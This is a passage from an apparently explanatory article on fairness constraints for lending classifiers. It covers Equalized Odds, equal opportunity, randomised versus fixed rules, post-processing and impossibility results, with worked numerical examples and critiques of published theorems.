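| Group 0, repayers | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Group 0, defaulters | 10% | 30% | 60% |
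| Group 1, repayers | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Group 1, defaulters | 40% | 20% | 40% |

No relabelling of the ratings makes the two groups alike. The population is still coupled, because the lender can approve applicants with good or fair histories in group 0 and only those with good histories in group 1, which gives both groups a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.4. A small change in the population would break this match. If 29% of the repayers in group 0 had fair histories and 21% had poor ones, the true-positive rates would be 0.79 and 0.80, and the only fixed rules that satisfy Equalized Odds exactly would be constant.

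Finding out whether a match exists can be hard when there are many values. Suppose that group 1 lives in six neighbourhoods. Five of them contain 7%, 11%, 13%, 22% and 29% of the group's repayers, and each contains half that share of its defaulters. Everyone else in the group lives in the sixth. In group 0, the lender knows only whether applicants have savings, which 50% of repayers and 25% of defaulters do. A non-constant fixed rule can comply only if some of the five percentages add up to exactly 50. No combination does, and the nearest totals are 49 and 51. If the lender approves applicants with savings in group 0 and the neighbourhoods with 7%, 13% and 29% in group 1, the true-positive rates are 0.5 in group 0 and 0.49 in group 1, and the false-positive rates are 0.25 and 0.245.

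Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given target. It is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses it to prove a similar result about risk scores. In the paper, an assignment of scores is fair if the two groups' positives have the same average score, their negatives do too, and each score matches the actual share of positives among the people who receive it. If everyone with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether a fair assignment can use more than one score is NP-complete, even when the groups have equal base rates. In the proof, one group can be sorted in only one non-trivial way, which sets a target that the other group can reach only if the corresponding Subset Sum problem has a solution.

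These results concern exact matches in the worst case. In the neighbourhood example, a lender that can accept a gap of one percentage point already has a good rule. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* makes a similar distinction for a related task, finding a rule with a smaller gap in selection rates that serves a firm's business equally well. The task is NP-hard in general, but the paper argues that this is unlikely to stop firms in practice.

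### How likely coupling is in real data

Tang and Zhang call the probabilities in their coupled example "crafted" and see no obvious reason why real ones should have the same property. Five years earlier, Woodworth and colleagues had remarked that for many populations there may be no fixed, non-constant classifier that meets Equalized Odds. Both are right about exact coupling with a few feature values, because it requires certain quantities to be equal when nothing forces them to be, and a tiny change in any of them destroys it.

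Coupling is more likely to hold approximately than exactly. As a rough benchmark, suppose that the four shares f₀, t₀, f₁ and t₁ of a yes-or-no feature were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of exact coupling would be zero, and the chance that a lender could use the feature in both groups with neither gap above 0.05 would be about 2%. The chance should be higher for real features, because many of them mean much the same thing in every group. If a steady income is about as common among repayers in one group as in the other, and likewise among defaulters, a single rule for both groups will have small gaps. It is harder to think of a reason why a feature would count in favour of one group's members and equally strongly against the other's, as in Tang and Zhang's example.

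We cannot tell from a sample whether a population is exactly coupled. Woodworth and colleagues point out that equal rates in a sample almost certainly do not mean equal rates in the population. Arithmetic alone can also make equal rates impossible in a sample. If a sample has two positives from one group and three from the other, the true-positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. If the numbers of negatives are also two and three, only constant or perfect predictions have equal rates. Larger samples can have the same problem. With 100 positives in one group and 401 in the other, the true-positive rates can be equal only at 0 and 1, although they can come very close at many other values.

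Woodworth and colleagues therefore replace exact compliance with a tolerance α, the largest gap they will allow in either rate. They prove that an auditor can tell a compliant classifier from one with a gap of at least α, with a probability of error below δ, if the sample size n satisfies

n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α²p),

where p is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and label. The auditor only has to check whether the larger gap in the sample exceeds α/2. In Tang and Zhang's populations, p is 0.1, because positives in group 1 are a tenth of all people. For a gap of 0.2 and a 5% risk of error, the formula asks for about 26,000 people.

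This guarantee is cautious. With 1,000 people from the uncoupled population, the measured gap in true-positive rates for the 65% accurate rule would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the true gap of 20 points would usually be clear. But the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap, and for a gap of 1 point the formula gives about 10 million people. No finite sample can show that a fixed rule meets Equalized Odds exactly, though an auditor with enough data can show that it comes close.

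## The same feature with randomised decisions

No useful fixed rule meets Equalized Odds in the uncoupled population, because a fixed rule can achieve only a few pairs of error rates in each group, and the useful pairs differ between the groups. A lender that randomises its decisions can achieve more pairs, because it can approve each kind of applicant with a chosen probability. It can then meet Equalized Odds with 60% accuracy using the same single feature.

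### The overlap of two regions

Within a group, the lender has four fixed options. The table gives the false-positive rate and then the true-positive rate of each.

| Approved within the group | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No one | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| People with the feature | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.2) |
| People without it | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.8) |
| Everyone | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

If the lender tosses a fair coin to choose between two options, its error rates are the average of the two options' error rates. With a biased coin, they can be anywhere on the line segment between the two points. By mixing all four options, the lender can reach exactly the points in the parallelogram with these four corners. This parallelogram is the group's attainable region. Hardt and colleagues use the same construction to correct a finished yes-or-no classifier, with the classifier's answer in place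 of the feature.

Equalized Odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender must choose from the overlap of the two regions. Group 0's parallelogram lies inside group 1's, so the overlap is group 0's region. Half of all people in this population are positive, so a classifier that satisfies Equalized Odds has an accuracy of (1 + t − f)/2. Accuracy is highest at the point farthest above the diagonal, (0.4, 0.6), where it is 60%.

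Group 0 reaches this point if the lender approves exactly the people with the feature. In group 1, let p₁ be the probability of approval with the feature and p₀ the probability without it. They must satisfy

0.7p₁ + 0.3p₀ = 0.4

0.2p₁ + 0.8p₀ = 0.6,

and the only solution is p₁ = 0.28 and p₀ = 0.68.

The lender could carry this out by drawing a lot for each applicant in group 1. With probability 0.40 it approves only if the applicant lacks the feature, with probability 0.28 it approves regardless, and with probability 0.32 it refuses regardless. It therefore ignores the feature in 60% of its decisions about group 1. Approving only the group 1 applicants who lack the feature would be right for 72.5% of the group, and the lottery lowers this to 60%, the same as in group 0.

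Equal opportunity lowers accuracy less than Equalized Odds does. In group 1, the lender can approve everyone without the feature. In group 0, it can approve everyone with the feature and half of the rest. The true-positive rate is then 0.8 in both groups and accuracy is 67%, but the false-positive rates are 0.7 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. In the coupled population, randomising doesn't help, because the two groups' parallelograms are identical and a fixed rule already reaches their best corner, (0.3, 0.8).

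The lender in the opening example approved people with a steady income, which put group 0 at (0.3, 0.8) and group 1 at (0.1, 0.8). It could not have moved group 0 to group 1's point, which is outside group 0's region, because with steady income as the only feature, a true-positive rate of 0.8 in group 0 comes with a false-positive rate of at least 0.3. The best choice that meets Equalized Odds is to move group 1 to (0.3, 0.8) by approving 94% of its applicants with a steady income and 23% of those without one. On average, 24 repayers in group 1 still get loans, but the number of defaulters who get them rises from 7 to 21. Overall accuracy falls from 81.5% to 74.5%.

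### How close a trained classifier came

The randomised classifier in Tang and Zhang's simulation had a gap of 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the fixed one. That is small for samples of 500 people. Group 1 has only about 50 positives in each sample, so one person changes its true-positive rate by 0.02.

The randomised classifier was 54% accurate, still six percentage points below the best compliant classifier. The type of model probably accounts for about half of this gap. The method trains a series of ordinary classifiers and draws one at random for each decision. If they are all simple logistic regressions, which cannot approve exactly the people for whom X differs from A, the best compliant mixture is 57% accurate. The other three points are no larger than the variation between runs that Tang and Zhang report.

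They also compared five methods on real data, including census records used to predict income. Hardt and colleagues' randomised method violated Equalized Odds the least but did not have the lowest error.

### When an informative compliant classifier exists

The example is a case of a general result. Suppose that there are finitely many groups, that each contains people with both labels, and that the lender knows everyone's group. An informative classifier that meets Equalized Odds then exists if and only if features and label are dependent within every group. (It may still be less accurate than a constant guess.)

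The proof rests on the shape of the attainable region, which has three properties however many values the features take:

- It is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because the lender can mix two rules.
- It contains the diagonal, because the lender can ignore the features.
- It is symmetric about its centre, (0.5, 0.5), because the lender can reverse every decision.

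Suppose first that features and label are independent in some group. Every feature value then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so that group's region shrinks to the diagonal. A classifier that meets Equalized Odds puts all groups at the same point, so every group must be on the diagonal and the classifier is not informative.

Now suppose that features and label are dependent in every group. Each group then has some feature values with a likelihood ratio above 1. Approving exactly the people with these values gives a false-positive rate f and a larger true-positive rate t. Let D be the difference t − f, which is the largest that any rule can achieve in that group. If the lender follows this rule half the time, and otherwise ignores the features and approves with probability 1 − (f + t)/2, the group's rates are

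(1/2 − D/4, 1/2 + D/4).

Each group's point is on the same line through the centre. The lender can move a group towards the centre by deciding more of that group's cases with a fair coin, so it can bring every group to the point of the group with the smallest D. The resulting classifier meets Equalized Odds, and its true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by half the smallest D.

The best compliant classifier achieves a difference of at least half the smallest D and at most the smallest D. In the uncoupled population, D is 0.2 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, and the best classifier achieves the full 0.2. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the weakest group determines how well a compliant classifier can perform. But different groups can be the weakest at different false-positive rates, and the best compliant classifier then performs worse than the lender could in any single group.

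Suppose, for example, that half of each group would repay. In group 0, half of the repayers have a guarantor and no defaulter does. In group 1, half of the defaulters have an earlier default on record and no repayer does. The lender can decide correctly for 75% of each group by approving people with a guarantor in group 0, which gives the point (0, 0.5), and people with a clean record in group 1, which gives (0.5, 1). The best point in the overlap is (1/3, 2/3), so the best classifier that meets Equalized Odds decides correctly for only 67%. It approves everyone with a guarantor and a third of the rest in group 0, and two thirds of the people with a clean record in group 1.

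The most extreme case is a group whose features are unrelated to the label. A lender might be able to predict every outcome in group 0 but know nothing about group 1 that helps predict repayment. To satisfy Equalized Odds, it must approve repayers and defaulters in group 0 at the same rate, so it can't use its predictions to tell them apart.

The result can fail with infinitely many groups. Tang and Zhang allow a continuous protected attribute, such as the share of a city's residents who belong to an ethnic group. The features could then be informative at every value of A, but less and less so as A approaches some limit. The differences D would then have no positive lower bound, and no informative classifier could satisfy Equalized Odds.

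### A gap in Tang and Zhang's theorem

Tang and Zhang's Theorem 6 has different assumptions and is false as stated. They assume that features and label are dependent and that someone has already trained a non-trivial yes-or-no classifier on the group and the features. They conclude that a lender can always turn this classifier into a non-trivial one that meets Equalized Odds, using only the original classifier's answer and the applicant's group. This kind of adjustment is called post-processing.

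One problem is that features and label can be dependent in the whole population merely because both are related to the group. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in group 0 would repay, and 30 of 100 in group 1. Suppose also that 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 live in the north of the city, among repayers and defaulters alike. Then 57 of the 90 repayers live in the north but only 43 of the 110 defaulters, so a lender that approves northerners does better than chance overall. Within each group, however, address is independent of repayment, so every classifier that satisfies Equalized Odds is on the diagonal.

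The starting classifier can also be the problem when the features are informative in every group. In the uncoupled population, the most accurate classifier approves all of group 0 and no one in group 1. It approves 80% of all positives and 40% of all negatives, so it is non-trivial for the population as a whole. But it gives everyone in a group the same decision, so a lender that sees only the decision and the group can only choose one probability of approval for each group. Equalized Odds forces the two probabilities to be equal, which leaves an accuracy of 50%, although a compliant classifier with 60% accuracy exists. The theorem therefore fails in Tang and Zhang's own population, and for the unconstrained model in their simulation.

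The proof goes wrong at the start, because the two assumptions do not imply that the classifier's true-positive rate differs from its false-positive rate in every group. If we assume this directly, the theorem is correct for finitely many groups, by the argument above with the classifier's answer as the only feature. The lender in the opening example satisfies this stronger assumption, which is why adjusting its decisions gives a useful result.

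Woodworth and colleagues had described this kind of failure five years earlier. In their example, group membership predicts the label correctly for 90% of people, and the feature does so for 80%. Post-processing turns the most accurate classifier into a constant that is right half the time, although predicting from the feature alone would satisfy Equalized Odds.

### Adjusting the score instead

The lender can avoid this failure by adjusting the scores instead of the yes-or-no answers. In the uncoupled population, the probability of a positive label in group 0 is 0.75 with the feature and 0.57 without it. In group 1, it is 0.09 with the feature and 0.47 without it. Both of group 0's scores are above a cutoff of one half and both of group 1's are below it, so the yes-or-no answers lose all information about the feature. A lender that keeps the scores can still distinguish the four kinds of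 applicant and reach (0.4, 0.6).

Hardt and colleagues prove that this always works if the score is η, the exact probability of a positive label given group and features. Suppose a compliant classifier uses the whole application. A lender that sees only η and the group can imitate it by drawing a random application with the same η and group, and giving the classifier's answer for that application. The imitation has the same error rates because, among people who share η and group, the rest of the application is unrelated to the label. The best compliant classifier therefore needs only η and the group.

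Tang and Zhang say that their Theorem 6 also holds when the lender adjusts the score. This is nearly right, but η must vary within every group or, equivalently, features and label must be dependent there. In the example of the divided city, η is 0.6 for everyone in group 0 and 0.3 for everyone in group 1, so the score is no more useful than the answers.

In practice, lenders have only an estimate of η. Hardt and colleagues bound the resulting loss. They compare the share of a group's positives that score above a cutoff under the estimate with the share under η, and do the same for its negatives. If these shares differ by at most d for every group and cutoff, the estimate yields a compliant classifier whose error is at most 2√2·d above the best possible. For d = 0.01, this is just under three percentage points.

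The bound helps little when the score comes from a restricted model. Woodworth and colleagues show this for linear models that may use only one input. In their example, the model uses group membership because it is the slightly better predictor, so everyone in a group gets the same score. Adjusting that score gives a constant classifier, just as adjusting the answers does.

### Adjusting afterwards or training with the constraint

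A lender can also impose Equalized Odds while training the classifier, which is called in-processing. In Theorem 7, Tang and Zhang prove that post-processing reaches exactly the error rates that in-processing could reach if it met one more condition: among people in the same group who got the same answer from the original classifier, positives and negatives must have the same chance of approval. Post-processing has to meet this condition because it has no information that distinguishes these people. In-processing doesn't have to meet it, so it can never do worse than post-processing.

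The extra condition explains the whole difference between 50% and 60% in the uncoupled population. The original classifier refused everyone in group 1, so post-processing must give the group's positives and negatives the same chance of approval. In-processing can use the feature to approve 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives.

This comparison applies to post-processing that adjusts yes-or-no answers. In-processing cannot beat post-processing that adjusts η, which already gives the best compliant classifier, and Tang and Zhang regard the two results as complementary. Their comparison also requires that in-processing can produce every classifier that post-processing can. If the lender in the opening example trained under the constraint but could use only fixed rules, it would find only the constant classifiers. It reaches 74.5% by using randomisation to adjust its original answers.

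Woodworth and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train a classifier that roughly satisfies Equalized Odds on half of the data, then use the other half to reduce the remaining gap by post-processing. In the uncoupled population, a lender that considers only fixed rules and at first tolerates a gap of 0.2 would choose to approve people for whom X differs from A, with 65% accuracy. This rule is informative in both groups, so post-processing can remove the gap and produce the best compliant classifier, with 60% accuracy. However, the training step can be slow because learning a compliant yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general, as Woodworth and colleagues also prove.

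### Continuous features

The best compliant classifier has to randomise its decisions for only a few kinds of applicant. As Agarwal and Deshpande note, randomising never improves accuracy when there is no fairness requirement. Accuracy is a weighted sum of the approval probabilities, so without that requirement the best probability for each kind of applicant is 0 or 1. With two groups, Equalized Odds adds two equations. A standard result about linear programs implies that at least one of the best classifiers then has at most two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, however many values the features have. In the uncoupled population, these are the probabilities for the two kinds of applicant in group 1.

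Finer features put fewer people in each kind, so fewer are subject to the lottery. With continuous features, the lender needs no lottery. The precise condition is that the features are "atomless", which for ordinary numerical data means that no single value has positive probability among any group's positives or negatives.

The reason is a theorem that Lyapunov published in 1940. It concerns a finite number of atomless distributions over the same features. Each set of feature values has a list of probabilities, one from each distribution, and Lyapunov proved that the lists for all possible sets form a convex region. In one group, a fixed rule is a set of accepted values. Its false positive rate is the probability of that set among the negatives, and its true positive rate is the probability of that set among the positives. If fixed rules can reach two pairs of rates, they can therefore reach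 every pair on the line between them, which previously required randomised decisions.

Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures*, extended the theorem to any finite number of possible decisions. In the lending case, their construction applies Lyapunov's theorem to the people in a group whom a randomised classifier approves with probability, say, 0.68. The theorem guarantees a set that contains exactly 68% of the positives and 68% of the negatives among them. The fixed rule approves the people in this set and refuses the others. It treats every other probability in the same way, so it has the same error rates as the randomised classifier.

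The number of distributions must be finite. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz give counterexamples for infinitely many distributions in a companion article, *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures* (1951). The number of possible decisions matters less. In *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (2005), Feinberg and Piunovskiy extend the result to very general sets of decisions.

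A fixed rule of this kind may in effect be a lottery. Suppose that the lender in the uncoupled population also records the exact moment of each application, and that the fraction of a second is evenly distributed and unrelated to group, feature or label. In group 1, the lender approves people without the feature if the fraction is below 0.68, and people with the feature if it is below 0.28. This rule is deterministic and puts both groups exactly at (0.4, 0.6), but two otherwise identical people who apply a thousandth of a second apart can get different decisions.

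When the continuous feature is informative, the lender can avoid such arbitrary splits, but the resulting rule may be perverse. Suppose that half of each group is positive, and that scores for positives and negatives are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their means are 0.5 and −0.5 in group 0, and 1 and −1 in group 1. The best compliant classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.31 and a true-positive rate of 0.69, which a cutoff at 0 achieves in group 0. No single cutoff gives these rates in group 1, where the score is more informative. A fixed rule can produce them by approving applicants who score above 0.51 or below −1.70 and refusing everyone in between.

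Hardt and colleagues point out that equal opportunity does not require randomised decisions when scores are continuous, because one cutoff per group is enough to match the true-positive rates.

### Fixed approximations in practice

Real records have limited precision, so a lender can usually only approximate a randomised classifier with a fixed one. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) studied how close the approximation can be. One reason to prefer a fixed classifier is that a randomised one can give the same person different answers on different occasions.

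Their method uses a hash function, which turns each application into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same application. The lender approves the applicant if this number is no higher than the intended probability of approval. Over many different applications, the error rates are close to the intended ones. If group 1 in the uncoupled population had 2,500 positives, all with different applications, its true-positive rate would typically be within about one percentage point of 0.6. But if the application contained only the group and the feature, the hash function would produce only four numbers, and the lender would be limited to the 16 fixed rules.

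Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that hashing can give two similar applicants different answers almost half the time, as if it had tossed a separate coin for each, even if the randomised classifier gives them nearly the same probability.

Wu and colleagues also consider drawing a single random number and using it for everyone. People with similar probabilities then nearly always get the same answer, but the error rates can be far from the intended ones. In group 1 of the uncoupled population, there would be a 0.28 probability that the lender approves everyone, a 0.40 probability that it approves only those without the feature, and a 0.32 probability that it approves no one. The lender would meet Equalized Odds on average over many draws, but each of these rules would violate it, with a gap of 0.2 for the second rule and 0.6 for the other two.

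They propose a compromise in which similar applications usually share a number and dissimilar ones usually do not. They prove that, with high probability, this keeps the overall results close to those of the randomised classifier, and that similar people are only moderately more likely to get different answers. Before using it, the lender must decide how to measure the similarity of two applicants.

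## Populations where equal error rates leave nothing better than a constant guess

An informative classifier that meets Equalized Odds may make more mistakes than a constant guess, which gives everyone the same answer. Whether any classifier that meets Equalized Odds can make fewer depends on how well the features separate positives from negatives in each group, and on how far the overall base rate is from one half.

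### The group that is hardest to predict

Within a group, the largest possible difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates is the total variation distance between the feature distributions of its positives and negatives. This distance is half the sum, over all feature values, of the absolute difference between the share of positives and the share of negatives with that value. In group 0 of the opening example, 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters have a steady income, so the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. In group 1 it is 0.7.

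Under Equalized Odds, the shared difference t − f is at most the smallest of these distances, here 0.5.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, turn this difference into a limit on accuracy. If π is the overall base rate, a classifier that meets Equalized Odds has

error ≥ min(π, 1 − π) × (1 − (t − f)).

They write t − f as the gap between the two groups' selection rates divided by the gap between their base rates. The two are equal because a compliant classifier selects a share f + πₐ(t − f) of group a. In the uncoupled population, the groups have base rates of 0.67 and 0.25, and the best compliant classifier selects 53% of the first and 45% of the second. Dividing the gaps gives 0.2, which matches t − f = 0.6 − 0.4. So a compliant classifier that selects similar shares of two groups with very different base rates must carry little information about the label.

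Let D be the smallest distance among the groups, and let τ again be the accuracy of the best constant guess. Together, the two limits imply that no compliant classifier has accuracy above

τ + min(π, 1 − π) × D.

For the opening example, this ceiling is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5, or 77.5%. The best compliant classifier there is 74.5% accurate. To see where the other three points go, we can write out the accuracy of a compliant classifier exactly. When π is at most one half, it is

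1 − π + π(t − f) − (1 − 2π)f.

The ceiling leaves out the last term, which is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 here. This term is zero if half of all people are positive or if the classifier makes no false positives. When π is above one half, the second condition is instead that the classifier misses no positives.

When outcomes are rare, the last term can be large. For the bank that screens for fraud, the ceiling is 94%, but subtracting the last term lowers it by 16 points to 78%. The ceiling is above τ whenever the features are informative in every group, so we can never use it to show that a constant guess is the best a lender can do.

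The limit on t − f seems realistic. The best shared difference can be below D, as in the example with guarantors and past defaults, but Matsui Smola and Smola found no such loss in real data. They took three datasets about income and reoffending, split each in ten ways, and considered rules that set cutoffs on an estimated score. In all 30 cases, the largest t − f under exact Equalized Odds equalled the largest t − f that any such rule achieved in the group harder to predict.

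### Allowing a small gap

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, extend the ceiling to classifiers that comply only approximately. Let α be the largest gap allowed in either rate, let r₀ and r₁ be the two groups' shares of the population, and let D₀ and D₁ be their distances. Accuracy is then at most τ plus the smaller of

min(π, 1 − π) × D₀ + r₁α and min(π, 1 − π) × D₁ + r₀α.

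When α = 0, this limit equals the ceiling above. A gap of α lets the lender improve its decisions for at most a fraction α of the other group, which is why the limit has an extra term. The limit therefore rises fastest as α grows when the group that is harder to predict is small.

In the uncoupled population, a tolerance of 0.2 raises the limit from 60% to 68%. The best classifier within that tolerance is 65.7% accurate, only slightly better than the fixed rule that approves people for whom X differs from A.

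Zhong and Tandon estimated the limits for three datasets that researchers often use to test fairness methods. The labels record whether a person reoffended within two years (COMPAS), passed the bar exam (Law School) or had a high income (Adult). The groups are white people and everyone else.

| | COMPAS | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the smaller group | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
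| Distance in the larger group | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Best constant guess | 55.8% | 52.2% | 75.5% |
| Limit under exact Equalized Odds | 69.5% | 72.4% | 89.0% |
| Limit with a tolerance of 0.05 | 72.3% | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| Limit without a fairness requirement | 80.1% | 81.4% | 91.4% |

Three existing methods for training fair classifiers stayed below these limits. But the limits are only as accurate as the estimated distances, which come from small neural networks trained to distinguish positives from negatives. If a network fails to detect part of the difference between the two, the estimated distance is too small and the limit is too strict.

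The COMPAS figures suggest that some estimates are far from the true values. Zhong and Tandon put the distance for the whole COMPAS population at 0.55. With distances of 0.31 and 0.34 within the groups, this is possible only if the groups' reoffending rates differ by at least 23 percentage points. In the version of the data that Matsui Smola and Smola use, the rates for Black and white defendants differ by 13 points.

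### Impossibility results about privacy

The first proofs that fairness can force a constant guess also required the learning algorithm to be differentially private. An algorithm is differentially private if a small change in its data can change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Someone who sees the resulting classifier therefore learns very little about whether a particular person's record was in the data.

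In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (2019), Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues argued that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates, even for a learner that knows the whole population. To prove this, they took a classifier that is fair in one population and looked for a similar population in which it is unfair. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found a mistake in this step. The classifier's true-positive rate in the second population is 1 in both groups, so it still satisfies equal opportunity.

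Agarwal proved a stronger result by a different method, in work that began with a 2020 master's thesis, *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning*. A differentially private learner that guarantees an at least approximately fair classifier can output only constant classifiers.

- Suppose the learner outputs some classifier with positive probability in one population. By differential privacy, it must also output that classifier with positive probability in any slightly different population, since a fixed multiple of zero is zero. A chain of small changes connects any two populations, so the learner might output the same classifier in every population. To keep its guarantee, it can only use classifiers that are fair in all of them.
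- A classifier that is not constant gives different answers to some person in group 0 and some person in group 1. Imagine a population in which everyone in group 0 has the first person's features and everyone in group 1 has the second person's, with both labels present in each group. The classifier's true-positive rate is then 0 in one group and 1 in the other.

This result holds however easy the prediction task is. Even if having a steady income determined every label in both groups, the private learner could not use that rule, because it would be unfair in other possible populations. Agarwal suggests that the conclusion could change if the learner faced a restricted set of populations, or if fairness were required only with high probability.

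The second of these relaxations does help, as Cummings and colleagues show that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability. A looser definition of privacy also helps, by adding a small constant to the permitted change in probability. A learner may then occasionally output a classifier on one dataset that it never outputs on a similar one, which breaks Agarwal's chain. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, use this looser definition in two methods for Equalized Odds, one of them a private version of Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) criticises the impossibility results for covering only the strict definition, which it says people rarely use in practice.

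### The impossibility without privacy

Pinzón and colleagues removed the privacy requirement. Their theorem, first published in *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints* (2022), concerns a lender that knows the population perfectly and has to be fair only on that population. For any set of two or more feature values, they construct a population in which no classifier that meets equal opportunity is more accurate than the best constant guess. The same is true for Equalized Odds, because it is stricter than equal opportunity.

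The construction uses three kinds of people. In one population that Pinzón and colleagues generated, 13% of people are in group 0 and have a 27% chance of repaying, 10% are in group 0 and have an 86% chance, and the remaining 77% are in group 1 and all have an 89% chance. Approving everyone would be the correct decision for about 81% of people. Refusing those with a 27% chance would raise this to 87%, but it would also turn away 30% of group 0's repayers. To meet equal opportunity, the lender would then have to turn away 30% of group 1's repayers. Because everyone in group 1 has the same chance of repaying, this would mean refusing 30% of the whole group, and 89% of those refusals would be mistakes. The net loss of correct decisions in group 1 would be about three times the net gain in group 0.

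Pinzón and colleagues explain the result with a different plot from Hardt and colleagues'. The horizontal axis is a classifier's error, and the vertical axis is group 1's true-positive rate minus group 0's. If there are finitely many kinds of people, the points for all classifiers fill a convex polygon whose corners are deterministic classifiers. Classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity lie on the horizontal line at zero, as do both constant classifiers. The better constant classifier has the lowest error of any classifier on this line if and only if it is at the left end of the line's segment inside the polygon.

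Changing the decision about one kind of person moves the point in this plane by a fixed step, whatever the lender decides about everyone else. Pinzón and colleagues use this to find all the corners quickly by sorting the steps by direction. With 1,000 feature values and two groups, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ fixed rules, too many to check one by one, but only 2,000 steps to sort.

### An example with informative features in both groups

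In the construction above, the features are independent of the label in group 1, so Equalized Odds would rule out every informative classifier anyway. Pinzón and colleagues also give an example without this peculiarity. For 800 people, it looks like this:

| | Positives | Negatives | Chance of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, without the feature | 135 | 165 | 45% |
| Group 0, with the feature | 75 | 25 | 75% |
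| Group 1, without the feature | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Group 1, with the feature | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Approving everyone gives the right decision for 520 people, or 65%. The most accurate classifier refuses only the people in group 0 who lack the feature, and it decides correctly for 550 people, or 68.75%. But its true-positive rate is 1 in group 1 and only 0.36 in group 0.

Suppose the lender starts by approving everyone and then lowers the true-positive rate by one percentage point in both groups. In group 0, it refuses on average 2.1 positives and 2.6 negatives, a gain of about 0.5 correct decisions. In group 1, it loses the fewest correct decisions by refusing people without the feature. It then refuses 3.1 positives and 1.0 negatives, a loss of about 2.1 correct decisions. The net loss is about 1.6, and each further one-point reduction loses at least as many. The best classifier that meets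 equal opportunity is therefore the constant one that approves everyone, with 65% accuracy.

The hardest group alone would limit accuracy to 67.5%. Because the feature is informative in both groups, some informative classifiers meet Equalized Odds here, but the most informative of them is only 53% accurate. Its true-positive rate is 0.52 and its false-positive rate is 0.44, so it labels nearly half of the positives as negative in a population where most people are positive.

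### When equal opportunity leaves room for a better guess

Without a fairness requirement, a lender can beat a constant guess exactly when some people are more likely than not to be positive and others are more likely than not to be negative. Pinzón and colleagues prove that a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and still beat a constant guess if each group contains both kinds of people. Their example does not meet this condition, because everyone in group 1 is more likely than not to be positive.

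*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021), an early version of their work, contains the direct proof. If refusing everyone is the better constant guess, the lender can instead approve a few people in each group whose chance of repaying is above one half, choosing how many to approve in each group so that the true-positive rates match. Each of these approvals is more likely to be right than wrong, so accuracy goes up. If approving everyone is the better constant guess, the lender can instead refuse a few people in each group whose chance of repaying is below one half.

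Pinzón and colleagues altered the Adult census data to show how real data might break the condition, using sex as the group. They kept the six most relevant columns, reduced each to two values, and randomly lowered the probability of a positive label by 30% for both men and women. The most accurate classifier that met equal opportunity then predicted a negative label for everyone. They also trained a random forest, a standard prediction model, on the altered data, and the most accurate cutoff on its scores also gave everyone a negative prediction.

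Each change makes a constant guess harder to beat. Dropping columns and merging values both bring people's chances closer to the average. If the last change multiplies every chance by 0.7, approval remains the better guess only for people whose original chance was above 71%. Pinzón and colleagues say that the problem should not arise in real datasets whose features contain enough information about the label. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since they chose the changes to produce the problem.

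### An exact condition for equal opportunity

The journal version of the paper also states a condition, made up of four inequalities, that is meant to be necessary and sufficient, but it is wrong. According to the theorem, a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity can be better than a constant one if and only if at least one of the inequalities holds. The proof of the simpler condition relies on this theorem, but states that this is possible if and only if none of them holds.

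Neither version is correct. In the example with 800 people, none of the four inequalities holds, and a constant is the best compliant classifier. If both groups contain people with chances of 0.8 and people with chances of 0.2, again none of the inequalities holds, but a compliant classifier can beat a constant. The inequalities also don't account for group size, because they use each group's base rate where they should use the share of the whole population that is in the group and positive.

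We can derive a correct condition from the reasoning about small changes. Let wₐ be the share of the population that is in group a and positive. Let sₐ be the highest chance of a positive label for any feature value in the group, and iₐ the lowest. Suppose the lender starts by refusing everyone and then raises the true-positive rate by a small amount d in every group. In group a, it must approve positives who make up a share wₐd of the population. If it finds them among people whose chance is q, it also approves 1/q − 1 negatives for every positive. The change in accuracy from group a is therefore

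wₐd(1 − (1/q − 1)) = wₐd(2 − 1/q),

which is largest when q = sₐ. Refusing everyone is the best compliant choice if and only if these changes do not add up to a gain:

Σ wₐ(1/sₐ − 2) ≥ 0, summed over the groups.

Checking small changes to the policy of refusing everyone is enough to show whether any compliant classifier is more accurate. If one were, the lender could follow it for a small, randomly chosen share of applicants and refuse the rest, and this mixed policy would also be compliant and more accurate than refusing everyone.

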